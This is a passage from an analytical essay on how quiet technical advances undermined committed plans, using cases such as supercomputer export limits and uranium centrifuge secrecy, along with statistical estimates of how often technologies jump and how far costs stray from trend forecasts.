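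On this reasoning, machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable, and machines of 7,000 MTOPS would be by 1997. The study was much of the basis for the limits President Clinton announced in October 1995. Officials therefore set the civilian limit at a speed their own advisers expected to be uncontrollable within about a year of the limit taking effect.

Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), objected in *Export Controls* (1998) that the Stanford researchers had offered no empirical evidence that the machines were uncontrollable, and had not done the assessment the government requested of what rival countries could do with them. GAO's own check of foreign suppliers suggested that Russia and China could not easily get machines above 2,000 MTOPS elsewhere without restrictions, since Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls. GAO also found no evidence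 that Russia or China had secretly upgraded American machines beyond the limit.

Some computers did leak, though. After the 1996 change, 17 went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million, and moving the machines to a commercial centre took two years of negotiation. On-site checks could confirm where a computer was but not what its owner was doing with it. By January 2002 the United States had a backlog of about 700 checks in China.

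Goodman and Wolcott returned to the subject with Patrick Homer in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), which tested the export control's three basic premises: some problems important to national security require powerful computers, some countries of concern have the skill to work on those problems, and the computers have features that make them controllable. If any premise failed, the control had no purpose. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer also proposed that officials judge each machine by the highest speed it could reach after upgrades.

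Officials applied such tests loosely, as the last large increase under the old measure shows. In January 2002 the government raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS because it expected ten companies to sell large numbers of servers containing 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. But GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that one company, Unisys, was making them. Defense officials told the auditors that they had based the limit on the market and on what they thought they could control. Computers at or below the new limit could meet 98% of the Defense Department's military computing needs.

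The State Department responded that clusters had already made effective control impossible. But an October 2001 Defense Department analysis had found that a cluster did not match a single high-performance machine. Experts told GAO that a home-made cluster could be harder to operate than to build, because its owners lacked the manufacturer's software and had to do much of the work by hand. Clusters therefore weakened the control before they made it useless, and raising the limit, as exporters wanted, gave up some of the delay the control might still have provided.

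The government replaced the measure in 2006, after members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's looser successor, reached an agreement the previous December. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) introduced "adjusted peak performance", measured in weighted teraflops (trillions of floating-point operations per second). The formula gave more weight to vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers. According to GAO (2006), the president told Congress that the new formula was better at separating special-order supercomputers from commercial ones. GAO still found, as it had in 2001 and 2002, that the president had not fully justified the new limit.

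If the Stanford researchers were right about resellers and second-hand machines, the controls delayed rivals by about two years for each generation of computers. Ordinary chips suggest a longer delay of about six years, since a single Itanium processor ran at 6,500 MTOPS in 2002, almost the civilian limit of 1996. Rivals under these controls always had computers, but they were a few years old by American standards.

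The direct cost of the controls was modest. Licence applications for computer equipment, technology and software for China were worth $35 million in the 2004 financial year, while the United States exported $780 million of computers and components there. The number of computer export licences had already fallen from 395 in 1995 to 42 in 1997. The computer industry argued that the greater danger was that foreign firms would take the sales and spend the profits on research. But in 2001 Japan, the other leading exporter, sold no machines of 85,000 MTOPS or more to China, Russia or India.

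The supercomputer case is an imperfect example of a quiet advance. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed supercomputer limits obsolete, and the government's own advisers studied clusters at length. The retreat also had political causes. The Soviet Union had collapsed, and CoCom ended in 1994 partly because its members no longer agreed on which countries to restrict. The limits would probably have risen without clusters, but by far less than a factor of a thousand.

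### Uranium enrichment

The first American plants for enriching uranium to bomb grade were enormous. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* quotes Scott Kemp of MIT, who describes the wartime plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, as covering 44 acres under one roof, with some 12,000 workers at its peak. Such a plant would be hard for a country to pay for and harder to hide. Gas centrifuges could enrich uranium in a far smaller plant. American scientists had considered them during the war and given them up as unreliable, but German and Soviet researchers continued working on them.

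American officials acted against the centrifuge before they fully understood the danger. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) uses declassified documents to show that in 1954 the United States stopped Brazil from buying three centrifuges from a firm in occupied West Germany. The machines had little capacity, but the State Department considered the sale "contrary to U.S. interests".

By 1960 a contractor had warned the Atomic Energy Commission in a study that a small, secret centrifuge plant would not be too difficult to build. The commission's chairman, John McCone, and the secretary of state, Christian Herter, asked Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to classify their research. McCone doubted that anyone could keep the technology secret but thought it was "worth trying". British experts pointed out that important research was already public. During 1960 and 1961 all four governments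 nevertheless agreed to classify their research.

The negotiations publicised what centrifuges could do. Details leaked to a trade publication, and on 11 October 1960 The New York Times put the story on its front page. Secrecy still had some effect. By late 1966 only 495 Americans had clearance for centrifuge information, compared with 20,000 for the older enrichment method. But barely 15 years after the agreement, the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole the technology, and his organisation later supplied Iran.

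Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, examines the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and concludes that nearly all states could build the basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or materials that export controls could stop. Kemp argues that theft is the wrong thing to worry about. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that Kemp counted 14 countries that had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Kemp dates the disappearance of the technical barrier to the 1970s and 1980s, by which time ordinary engineering had caught up with a machine that had changed little.

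Kemp therefore argues that governments should concentrate on why states want nuclear weapons. In an interview with MIT News, *3 Questions* (2014), Kemp noted that most countries able to build them have not done so. Security ties, trade and the shame attached to the weapons gave them reasons to refrain. Kemp conceded that Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed to build them because of weak institutions, and that technology controls can make such weaknesses worse.

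Peter Jenkins, a former British diplomat, replied in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that the article was well researched and deserved debate, but was unlikely to settle whether to restrict the supply of technology or reduce the demand for weapons, a question that had divided American nuclear experts since 1945. Cleary makes a case for doing both in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*. Cleary's studies of American pressure suggest that combining threats and rewards can persuade a country to give up making nuclear fuel, though Washington may have to put other interests at risk. Such pressure doesn't require the technology to be scarce, so it can continue after a supply control has failed.

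The secrecy agreement delayed the spread of centrifuges by at most about 15 years, and perhaps less, since several countries might not have pursued them any earlier without it. It took diplomatic effort and caused some embarrassment for West Germany, which feared that classified research would look like a weapons programme. If Kemp is right, the more serious harm was that governments kept trusting controls after the technical barrier had gone.

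The centrifuge is a clearer example of an advance that undermined a critical assumption than of one that drew little attention. McCone imposed secrecy because he had noticed it. The later change was quieter. No single announcement marked when an average industrial country could build a centrifuge, and a planner who watched only for new enrichment methods would have missed it.

### Is a temporary control worth having?

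None of these controls kept its input scarce permanently, but a control only has to last as long as the danger or the preparation it is meant to cover. Soviet computing is the strongest evidence for this. McLoughlin and Fergusson write that CoCom's effect became clear when the Eastern bloc collapsed and outsiders saw how poor its technology was. Central planning must explain much of that weakness, but if the controls added even a few years to the lag, those years came before the Soviet Union broke up. Desktop computers later exceeded the export limit, but by then it did not matter to the Cold War.

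The secrecy agreement on centrifuges may have been useful in a similar way. It was still holding when the Nonproliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and gave states a reason to renounce the bomb even if they could build it. Nobody can show that secrecy made the treaty possible, but the treaty would have been harder to negotiate if there had been many centrifuge plants in 1965.

A temporary control can also do harm. Denying a rival an input for a few months is not worth it if the rival responds by building a permanent substitute, as Germany did with nitrogen. The supercomputer limits carried less of this risk because most of the demand for faster processors and clusters came from commercial customers everywhere, who would have wanted them without any export control. Officials who believe a control is permanent may also fail to prepare for its end, as Kemp complains.

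So the value of a control depends on how its owner uses the delay, how much the control speeds up development of a substitute, and whether anyone checks that it still works. The US government repeatedly reviewed its limits on computer exports, and Congress required a written justification for each increase, but the reviews followed the market more closely than the military risk.

| Control | Years bought | Main cost | What replaced the scarce input |
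|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade of Chilean nitrate, 1914–1918 | under half a year for explosives; two to three years for the full quantity | a stronger German nitrogen industry after the war | ammonia from the Haber-Bosch process, and cyanamide |
| Supercomputer export limits, 1992–2006 | roughly two to six for each generation of machines | licensing, inspections and some lost sales | faster ordinary processors and clusters |
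| Centrifuge secrecy, from 1960 | at most about 15 | diplomatic effort, and misplaced trust in controls | small centrifuge plants in place of vast ones |

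## How often do quiet advances break plans?

The plans described so far are on record because something went wrong with them, so we can't use them to estimate how often quiet advances break plans. That would require also counting the plans that survived.

No study seems to have counted the plans that technical advances broke. The closest research covers business strategies that fail for any reason, and its estimates are poor. Cândido and Santos (2015), in *Strategy implementation*, reviewed published estimates of how often companies fail to carry out a new strategy or get poor results from it. The estimates ranged from 7% to 90%. Most of the higher ones came from consulting firms, which sell help with strategy and so benefit from a high figure. When Cândido and Santos asked for studies they could not find, several of the firms no longer had reports that other researchers were still quoting.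 Cândido and Santos concluded that the true rate "remains to be determined".

Other research covers why companies fail but not how often. CBS News' *When Growth Stalls* summarises work by Olson, Van Bever and Verry on successful companies whose revenue suddenly stopped growing. Common causes include a premium market position that backfires and managers abandoning the core business too early. A cheap new technique could be behind either, but the list does not separate such cases from ordinary bad management.

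### The cases so far

The table sets ten cases against the four tests. The last column gives the result of the counterfactual check.

| Case | Committed plan | Critical assumption | Advance falsified it | Low salience at commitment | Without the advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New long-distance fibre networks | yes | yes | partly | no | smaller losses |
| Fibre unsuited to multiplexing | yes | yes | yes | uncertain | probably a sound purchase |
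| Gas import terminals | yes | yes | yes | yes | some bad years, then recovery |
| TXU buyout | yes | yes | yes | doubtful | unclear |
| Manhattan piers | yes | yes | partly | probably in the 1950s, not by 1962 | slower decline |
| Brooklyn piers | yes | yes | yes | partly | probably paid for themselves |
| Compact fluorescent bulbs | yes | yes | yes | no | about half the household market |
| Blockade of Chilean nitrate | yes | doubtful | yes | unclear | a longer shortage in Germany |
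| Supercomputer export limits | yes | yes | partly | no | limits raised more slowly |
| Centrifuge secrecy | yes | yes | yes | no | secrecy might have lasted longer |

Only the gas import terminals pass all four tests without reservation, though the Brooklyn piers come close. Most cases fail the low-salience test, and in four of the ten, the planners or their advisers clearly knew about the advance. Technical change upset most of these plans to some degree, but it rarely surprised the planners.

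One clear pass in ten shows that a famous example can look much weaker on inspection, though it is not a base rate. A larger study had a similar result. Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School argued that leading companies fail when they keep improving their products beyond what customers need, while a cheaper and at first inferior product catches up. *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports surveys and interviews with experts on 77 cases that Christensen and a co-author had offered as examples of this pattern. Only seven of the 77, or 9%, had all four elements the theory requires. In 60 cases the experts doubted that the established companies had gone beyond what customers needed, and in 29 those companies did not fail.

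### Advances that did not come

The count should also include predicted breakthroughs that failed to arrive, because in each case the plans that relied on the old state of affairs turned out to be right.

Christensen made some of these predictions. He and Joseph Bower warned that makers of 2.5-inch disk drives were ignoring a smaller 1.8-inch format that would let new competitors displace them. Gary Marks, a marketing executive at the drive maker Conner Peripherals, disagreed in public, and they replied that he was making "exactly the mistake we warn against". The 1.8-inch drive later went out of production, while the 2.5-inch drive became one of the industry's two main formats. In 2003 Christensen also predicted that ultrasound would displace X-rays and other radiation imaging, but radiation imaging improved faster and ultrasound kept to specialised uses such as prenatal care. A hospital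 that bought X-ray equipment that year was relying, probably without knowing it, on the critical assumption that ultrasound would not displace X-rays, and the assumption held.

A 2007 American energy law required suppliers to use 100 million gallons of cellulosic biofuel, which is made from straw, wood chips and grasses, in 2010 and 16 billion gallons in 2022. The production process never became cheap enough. The Environmental Protection Agency cut the 2010 requirement to 6.5 million gallons and the 2022 requirement to 630 million, and most of the fuel that counted towards the later figure was gas from landfills and farms. Congress had planned on a technical advance that didn't happen, while companies that kept making ethanol from maize had correctly assumed that the rival process would stay expensive.

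Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance, are a more awkward example because the scientific advance did happen. In 1987 researchers found a ceramic that superconducts above 90 kelvin (about minus 183°C), warm enough to cool with cheap liquid nitrogen. AI Impacts estimates that the discovery was equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. Many people expected it to lead to power lines that lost no energy. But the ceramic is brittle and hard to make into long wires. Almost forty years later, superconducting cables carry power over only a few short stretches of the world's grids, and utilities that kept building with copper and aluminium are no worse off.

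### Counting jumps in technology

No list of plans exists, so the best substitute is a list of technologies. AI Impacts examined 38 trends in 21 areas, such as the length of bridges and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Twenty of the trends (53%) contained at least one jump of more than ten years' progress. Twelve (32%) contained a jump of more than a century's progress that was "robust", meaning it clearly departed from the earlier trend. Ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph and the first nuclear weapons, produced all of these robust jumps. The average trend had a 0.1% chance of such a jump in any year, or about 1.5% over a 15-year plan.

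Even this low rate is probably too high for an ordinary technology, because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. It collected about ninety suggestions from Facebook, Quora, a cash bounty and image searches for graphs with abrupt changes (AI Impacts, 2019). However, it followed some trends for only a short period and may have missed jumps outside that period.

The size of a jump also depends on the curve a researcher draws through the earlier points. The steamship Great Eastern, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ships had been growing at a steady percentage each year. British warships of the period had been growing faster than that, along a curve that steepened towards the 1860s. The Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

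A list made for another purpose gives a less selective sample. One researcher took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's list on the history of technology and judged, mostly from the encyclopedia entries, whether each had made a sudden leap. Nineteen probably had, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the 50, or 24%, had made big leaps, including printing, aviation, radar and the transistor. Leaving out printing, the average wait for a big leap was 88 years, counted from 1750 or from the technology's beginning if that was later. That is roughly a 1% chance a year for a technology that has a big leap at all. Across all 50, the chance is about 0.3% a year, or 4% over 15 years.

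These are one person's quick judgments, and someone looking for leaps may see too many. More careful measurements exist for eight of the 50 technologies, and they confirm a large jump in only three. The list also mixes broad fields, such as robotics and aviation, with narrow inventions, such as condoms and roller coasters, and a broad field has more places for a leap to occur. Wikipedia's editors compiled the list without leaps in mind, but they included technologies that had mattered, so it mostly leaves out inventions that went nowhere, which also belong in the denominator.

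A more basic objection to both samples is that plans can break without a jump, as the fibre networks' plans did, and a jump may not break any plans. The Great Eastern was a huge jump on most readings, but it ran at a loss for years.

### Every technology in seven markets

*Demystifying Disruption* (Sood and Tellis, 2010), a study of competition between technologies, comes closer to what a planner needs. It covers seven markets: electric lighting, data transfer, computer memory, printers, display monitors, music recording and painkillers. Sood and Tellis traced all 36 "platform technologies" ever sold in these markets, including those that stayed in a small niche. Each platform technology uses a different scientific principle, so fluorescent lamps and LEDs count separately, but long and compact fluorescent tubes count as one.

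About 55% of the 36 new technologies overtook the leading technology on the main measure of performance, such as storage capacity for computer memory. In 22% of cases, a firm selling the new technology also overtook the biggest firm selling the established one. The other 45% did neither. In a later article, also called *Demystifying Disruption*, Sood and Tellis (2014) described the chances of being disrupted as "rather low".

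Sood and Tellis tracked the seven markets for 53 to 127 years each, or 445 to 815 years in total. About 20 new technologies took the lead in that time, so the leading technology in a market changed roughly once every 22 to 41 years, a 2.5% to 4.5% chance a year. The biggest firm lost its place in about eight of those changes, a chance of roughly 1% to 1.8% a year.

These rates are much higher than the ones from the samples of jumps, mainly because a new technology can overtake an old one without a sudden leap. They may also be too high for the average market, because Sood and Tellis needed at least two technologies to observe competition and so left out markets where no rival ever appeared. And a technology that loses the technical lead may keep its customers. Incandescent bulbs dominated sales for decades after other lamps overtook them in efficiency, and a company that built a bulb factory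 in those decades could still have earned its money back.

Managers are most likely to dismiss a new technology that starts out worse than theirs. In the sample, 47% of the technologies started out worse, and 14% of the whole sample started out worse and then unseated the biggest firm. Those make up about five of the eight cases in which the biggest firm lost its place. Starting out worse is not the same as going unnoticed, but it is the only measure in these studies that comes close.

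### How far costs stray from their trend

All these counts sort history into events and non-events. A planner who relies on an input staying expensive might prefer to know how far its cost is likely to stray from a forecast. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, answer that with a simple model. They start from the fact that the costs of many technologies fall by a roughly constant percentage a year, as Moore's law describes for computer chips, and they add chance:

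y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, and μ, the drift, is its average yearly change. The last term, n, is a random shock, and its standard deviation, K, measures how much progress varies from year to year. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. Each shock changes the cost permanently, so a year of unusually fast progress lowers the starting point for every later year.

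The forecast takes the average change over the last m years and extends it h years ahead. It can go wrong because new shocks accumulate, which adds K² to the variance of the error for each year ahead, or hK² in total. It can also go wrong because the forecaster has only m years from which to estimate the drift. That estimate has a variance of K²/m, and the mistake repeats every year of the forecast, which adds h²K²/m. Together:

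variance of the error = K² × (h + h²/m)

The squared term makes long plans risky. With ten years of data, the typical error on a 20-year forecast is 2.8 times the error on a five-year forecast. With random shocks alone, it would be twice as large.

Suppose an input's cost has a K of 0.15, which Farmer and Lafond found for solar panels, and a planner uses ten years of data to make a ten-year plan. The bracket is 10 + 100/10 = 20, so the standard deviation of the forecast error is 0.15 × √20 = 0.67. If the cost ends up at a third of the forecast, the error is ln 3, or 1.10, which is 1.64 standard deviations. The chance of a cost that low or lower is about 5%.

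That 5% is too low, for two reasons. First, the planner has to estimate K from the same ten years, and accounting for that uncertainty with a Student t distribution raises the chance to about 7%. Second, shocks in the real data are correlated, so a year of fast progress tends to be followed by another. Ignoring this correlation led to predicted squared errors about half as large as those Farmer and Lafond observed. They matched the observed errors by setting a correlation parameter, θ, to 0.63. With that value, the chance in the example is 11% to 12%. The table extends the example to other horizons, using a normal distribution throughout.

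| Length of plan | Chance of ending three times below forecast, independent shocks | Same, correlated shocks (θ = 0.63) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.4% | 2% |
| 10 years | 5% | 11% |
| 15 years | 12% | 19% |
| 20 years | 17% | 24% |

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by using data up to various past dates to forecast what came next. They made 6,391 such forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, for 53 technologies ranging from transistors to beer. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts. Extreme errors were hardly more common than it implies, and on the longest forecasts progress was, if anything, slightly slower than the trend. The data did contain sudden breaks in trend, but they were not large or frequent enough to spoil the forecasts.

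*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that *Wright's law*, which relates cost to the total quantity produced so far, only slightly outperformed the simple time trend. When one method missed badly, the other usually missed by a similar amount in the same direction.

K varies widely and tends to be higher for technologies that improve quickly. For American milk it was 0.02, which makes a threefold miss in ten years practically impossible. With independent shocks, the chance of such a miss is 15% for transistors, where K was 0.24, and 26% for computer memory chips, where it was 0.38. Inputs that have recently been getting cheaper quickly are therefore the hardest to plan around, because even a forecast that accounts for the fall may be several times too high.

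Ignoring the trend is a much bigger mistake. Suppose the cost in the example has been falling by about 10% a year, as the cost of solar panels did, and the planner assumes it will stay flat. The cost then has about a 44% chance of ending the decade below a third of its present level, compared with the 5% chance of a threefold miss for a planner who followed the trend. Many of the plans in the earlier sections assumed a roughly flat cost.

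### What the model leaves out

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement, including crude oil, petrol and nuclear electricity. That made sense for a study of progress, but planners expect inputs like these, whose costs have not been falling, to stay scarce. Natural gas looked like such an input in 2003. The model cannot estimate the chance that a flat cost will suddenly start to fall.

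A plan can also break after a change much smaller than a factor of three. A fall of 27% to 43% from the June 2003 gas price was enough to make a new import terminal not worth building. Farmer and Lafond remark that the drop in gas prices after fracking was tiny compared with the fall in solar panel prices, which have dropped by a factor of about 2,330 since 1956. In a ten-year plan with a K of 0.15, the chance of a cost ending about 41% below forecast (a factor of 1.7) is about one in five, even with independent shocks.

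The model also leaves out substitutes. Even a perfect forecast of the cost of handling loose cargo would not have helped New York predict containers. Sood and Tellis's figures include substitutes, which is a good reason to use them to estimate the overall rate.

### From advances to broken plans

An advance breaks a plan only if it is large enough, it falsifies something the plan depends on, and the planner cannot adapt in time. Multiplying the probabilities of these three conditions gives a yearly hazard, the chance that a plan intact at the start of a year breaks during it. Each probability has to assume that the earlier conditions hold, so the chance of failing to adapt refers only to plans for which an advance has already falsified a critical assumption.

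| Input | Low | Middle | High | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a large enough advance | 2.5% | 3.5% | 4.5% | estimated from Sood and Tellis's seven markets |
| Chance that it falsifies a critical assumption | 30% | 50% | 80% | guess |
| Chance that the plan cannot adapt | 40% | 50% | 60% | guess, guided by two studies |
| Yearly hazard | 0.3% | 0.9% | 2.2% | product of the three |
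| Chance of a broken plan within 15 years | 4% | 12% | 28% | compounded from the yearly hazard |

The 40% comes from Sood and Tellis's markets, where eight of 20 new technical leaders also unseated the biggest firm. The 60% comes from the 77 famous cases in MIT Sloan Management Review, where the established companies foundered about 62% of the time. Neither study measured whether plans adapted, and a company can lose its lead without losing its investment, so both figures are stand-ins. The 40% may also include some cases where the new technology never touched the leader's main business. If so, the low estimate counts the same thing twice and is too low. Using the rate at which the biggest firms lost their place, without any of the guesses, gives 14% to 24% over 15 years, but that range rests on the same seven markets, so it is not independent support.

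Small yearly hazards add up. A plan with a 2% chance of breaking each year has a 26% chance of breaking within 15 years (1 − 0.98^15). At 5% a year, the chance is 54%. Both yearly rates are guesses, chosen to show how compounding works. The 2% is near the top of the range in the table. The 5% is higher than the rate at which any new technology took the lead in the seven markets, so a plan that depends on a single input would face a 5% hazard only if nearly every such change broke the plan.

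Some plans could reach that level for other reasons. A plan with three separate critical assumptions, each carrying the middle hazard, has a 33% chance of losing at least one within 15 years. Longer plans also face more risk. At 2% a year, the chance of a break is 10% over five years and 45% over thirty. These figures assume a constant hazard, but Sood and Tellis found that the danger from a new technology peaks fairly early in its life and then declines. They also found that the biggest firm fell about ten years after its technology lost the lead, so a pier or terminal that pays for itself within ten years of an advance may escape the damage.

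Controls that a government imposes on a rival may fail at a higher rate because they push the rival to innovate. The nitrate, supercomputer and centrifuge controls all lost most of their force within about 15 years, which, taken alone, would imply a rate well above 5%. But nobody can estimate how much higher the rate is without a list of the controls that held.

All these estimates include advances that planners noticed. In Sood and Tellis's data, five of the eight technologies that unseated a leader started out inferior. If the same share of advances were quiet, the range for a 15-year plan would fall from 4–28% to 3–18%. That share is another guess, and the ten cases above suggest it is too high, since only one of them was clearly quiet.

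## Could planners have seen these advances coming?

In each case, the evidence was public before anyone committed money to the plan, usually by several years. The table measures the length of the warning from two starting points: the first public demonstration of the technique and its first commercial use in the market the plan depended on. General recognition is when official forecasters or the planners themselves accepted the change.

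| Plan | Public demonstration | First commercial use | Main commitment | General recognition | Warning from demonstration | Warning from commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-distance fibre networks | 1987 (erbium amplifier) | 1996 (16-channel systems) | 1997–1999 | 1999 | 10–12 years | 1–3 years |
| Gas import terminals | 1997 (slickwater wells) | 2002 (horizontal shale wells) | 2003–2005 | late 2008 | 6–8 years | 1–3 years |
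| TXU buyout | 1997 | 2002 | October 2007 | late 2008 | 10 years | 5 years |
| Brooklyn piers | April 1956 | April 1956 | summer 1956 | about 1967 | under 3 months | under 3 months |
| Pier 76, Manhattan | April 1956 | April 1956 | August 1962 | about 1967 | 6 years | 6 years |
| Compact fluorescents | early 1990s (bright blue LED) | by 2010 (household bulbs) | 2005–2007 | about 2011 | 12–15 years | little or none |

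The table omits the government controls, which have no comparable dates.

Every plan except the Brooklyn piers had at least six years' warning if we count from the technique's demonstration, but four of the six had three years or less if we count from its commercial use. Counting from commercial use is fairer to the planners, because a demonstration only looks like a warning once the technique has succeeded. The erbium amplifier and the ceramic superconductor both date from 1987, and few telephone or power companies could have said then which would matter. The amplifier upset the bandwidth market within about 15 years, while the superconductor has barely affected the electricity grid.

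The gas dates are the least certain. Mitchell's slickwater wells were already commercial in 1997, which would give the terminal builders six to eight years of warning on either count. But it was horizontal wells that made shale a threat to imports, and the Texas regulator did not publish the first results from the Barnett until July 2003.

Planners often recognised these advances so late that they spent more money as a result. The Port of New York Authority, for instance, gave up on conventional piers only after its Brooklyn programme was due to finish. Even stock markets, which are supposed to react quickly, took about a year to react to the paper on TurboQuant, a way of compressing AI models' working memory.

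### Why visible evidence counted for little

The evidence often appeared in another industry. People planning gas imports followed tanker cargoes and pipeline statistics, not well records in Texas, and few port officials would have studied a trucking company. An industry can also fail to see that its own invention matters to its business. Dewar and colleagues cite Swiss watchmakers, who produced the first digital watch but dismissed it as a curiosity, and lost much of the market to Japanese firms. NTT may have made a similar mistake when it laid fibre that was poorly suited to multiplexing while its own laboratory was helping to develop the amplifier.

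The advances also started small. Ciena had 49 employees seven months before it shipped its first system, and the Ideal X carried 58 containers. Shale supplied 1.6% of American gas in 2000, so little that a national forecaster could ignore it. The number of producing wells in the Barnett shale then grew by about 41% a year for eight years.

Official forecasts mostly extended past trends. Even EIA's case for faster progress in drilling projected large LNG imports. Companies, regulators and lenders could consult the same forecast, so one mistake could spread to all of them. Dewar and colleagues developed their method because the US Army had also been planning by projecting current trends, up to 30 years ahead. They argue that this works in stable periods but not in uncertain ones. They also warn that technical experts tend to underestimate how quickly change can happen.

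Finally, many people had reasons to keep the old assumption. Telecoms analysts and builders were raising money on the claim that bandwidth would stay scarce, and New York's city government wanted to keep control of its piers. Dewar and colleagues observe that an organisation that has invested heavily in an assumption usually sees any threat to that assumption as bad news and does little to work out the consequences. In the 1920s the US Army's bureaucracy clamped down on the study of tank warfare, which survived only because some officers were politically skilful.

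Ignoring a new technique is often the right decision, though. Hospitals that kept buying X-ray machines after 2003 were right to ignore the prediction that ultrasound would replace X-rays. Planners would benefit more from a way to tell which signals are serious, and two groups of researchers have looked for one in patents.

### Predicting the rate of improvement from patents

In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) estimated how fast almost every patented technology improves, including those whose performance nobody has measured. They began with 5.1 million American patents granted between 1976 and 2015. Examiners had classified each patent under both an American and an international system. Singh and colleagues paired every class in one system with every class in the other and kept the pairs that shared at least 100 patents and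 more patents than chance would produce. That left 1,757 technology domains, which contain 97% of the patents.

They then measured how central each patent is in the network of citations. A patent is central if many of the chains of citations that connect other patents run through it. The score goes from 0 to 1, after an adjustment that makes patents from different years and fields comparable. For 30 technologies with known rates of improvement, Singh and colleagues fitted the formula

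K = e^(6.217X − 4.974) × e^(σ²/2)

where K is the yearly rate of improvement and X is the average centrality of the domain's patents. The second factor corrects for having fitted the formula to logarithms. Without it, an average centrality of 0.5 gives a rate of about 15% a year and 0.6 gives about 29%. Small differences in centrality therefore matter a great deal. In an earlier test of a closely related measure, its correlation with the logarithm of the true rate was 0.8. That is strong, but it leaves about a third of the variation unexplained.

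Most technologies improve slowly. About 83% of the domains improve by less than 25% a year, and more than 60% by less than 12.5%. The slowest, at 1.9%, covers devices for removing hair and wrinkles, and the fastest, at 228.8%, covers software for managing computer networks. The version published in 2021 gives a range of 2% to 216%, according to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*. Only 201 domains improve faster than 36.5% a year, the estimated rate for integrated circuits, and many of those are in software and telecommunications. The number of patents in a domain explains only about 2% of the variation in improvement rates, so a planner can't find the fast-improving domains by looking for those with the most patents.

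The results for the technologies in the earlier cases are mixed.

| Domain | Estimated improvement per year | Improvement over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic transmission | 44.9% | about 41 times |
| Lighting systems and fixtures | 16.6% | about 4.6 times |
| Oil and gas drilling | 6.5% | about 1.9 times |

The estimate of 44.9% a year for fibre would have been a useful warning, although it was too low for the boom years. At that rate, performance would have risen 4.4-fold in the four years when multiplexing raised the capacity of each American fibre about 100-fold. Part of the difference arose because carriers were catching up with equipment that already existed.

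The estimate that drilling improved by 6.5% a year would have been falsely reassuring, because terminal builders could have taken it as proof that American gas would stay expensive. A modest fall in the price of gas was enough to ruin them, and a technique's rate of improvement doesn't show how close it is to the price at which a plan fails.

The method would probably have missed the shipping container even if the patent data went back that far. McLean combined existing equipment, which may leave little trace in patents.

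### From patents to company earnings calls

In *The diffusion of disruptive technologies*, Bloom, Hassan and colleagues (2021) collected two-word phrases from American patents to identify new technologies. They removed phrases already in common use before 1970 and kept those in heavily cited patents. They then searched for these phrases in more than 300,000 earnings calls, in which executives of listed companies discuss results with investors. From the phrases that became much more common in the calls, they identified 29 technologies, including fracking.

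A technology counts as emerging in patents in the first year when the share of patents mentioning it reached half its eventual peak, and in earnings calls in the first year when the share of companies mentioning it reached a tenth of its peak. Fracking emerged in patents in 2005 and in calls in 2007. Machine learning emerged in patents in 2005 and in calls in 2015.

Thirteen of the 29 technologies were already being widely discussed when the records of calls began in 2002, so their lags are unknown. Of the other 16, patents came first for ten, by one to 13 years, calls came first for four, including cloud computing and smart devices, and the two dates coincided for two. The median lag was a year and a half, which is little time for someone planning a terminal or a pier.

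A planner could not have known these dates, because nobody can tell when a technology has reached half its peak until the peak has passed. The dates also depend heavily on the definition. *The Diffusion of New Technologies* (Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues, 2024) counted a phrase as emerging once its citation-weighted patents reached 100 and then grew by at least 10% a year for five years. By that rule, machine learning emerged in 1992, 13 years earlier than in the first study. The phrase "LED driver" (the circuit that powers an LED) emerged in 2005, two years before the American law on light bulbs, but nobody could have confirmed it until about 2010 because the rule requires five years of growth.

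The second study also gives a rough idea of how many false alarms to expect. Of the 1,286 technologies it found with a surge in patents, only 276 (about 21%) came up in more than 100 earnings calls. Some of the others were useful in small markets, and some may have become too familiar to mention. Still, a planner who had treated every surge as a threat would have been wrong about four times out of five, and perhaps more often, because even a widely discussed technology may break no plans.

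Both signals came too late for the terminal builders. The Texas well records became available in 2003, and fracking emerged in patents in 2005, by which time companies had already proposed more than 70 terminals. Patents may have been slow to reflect slickwater because it partly revived an old method. The TXU buyers, by contrast, committed their money two years after the surge in patents.

### Assumption-based planning

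Planners using assumption-based planning, the RAND method, do not need to predict which technique will succeed. They list the plan's critical assumptions, pick out the vulnerable ones and define signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions for each. A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly shows the assumption becoming more or less vulnerable. A shaping action is meant to make the assumption hold, or to make it fail if the planners would prefer that. A hedging action prepares the organisation in case the assumption fails. To find hedges, Dewar and colleagues suggest imagining a world in which the assumption has already failed and working out what the organisation would wish it had done.

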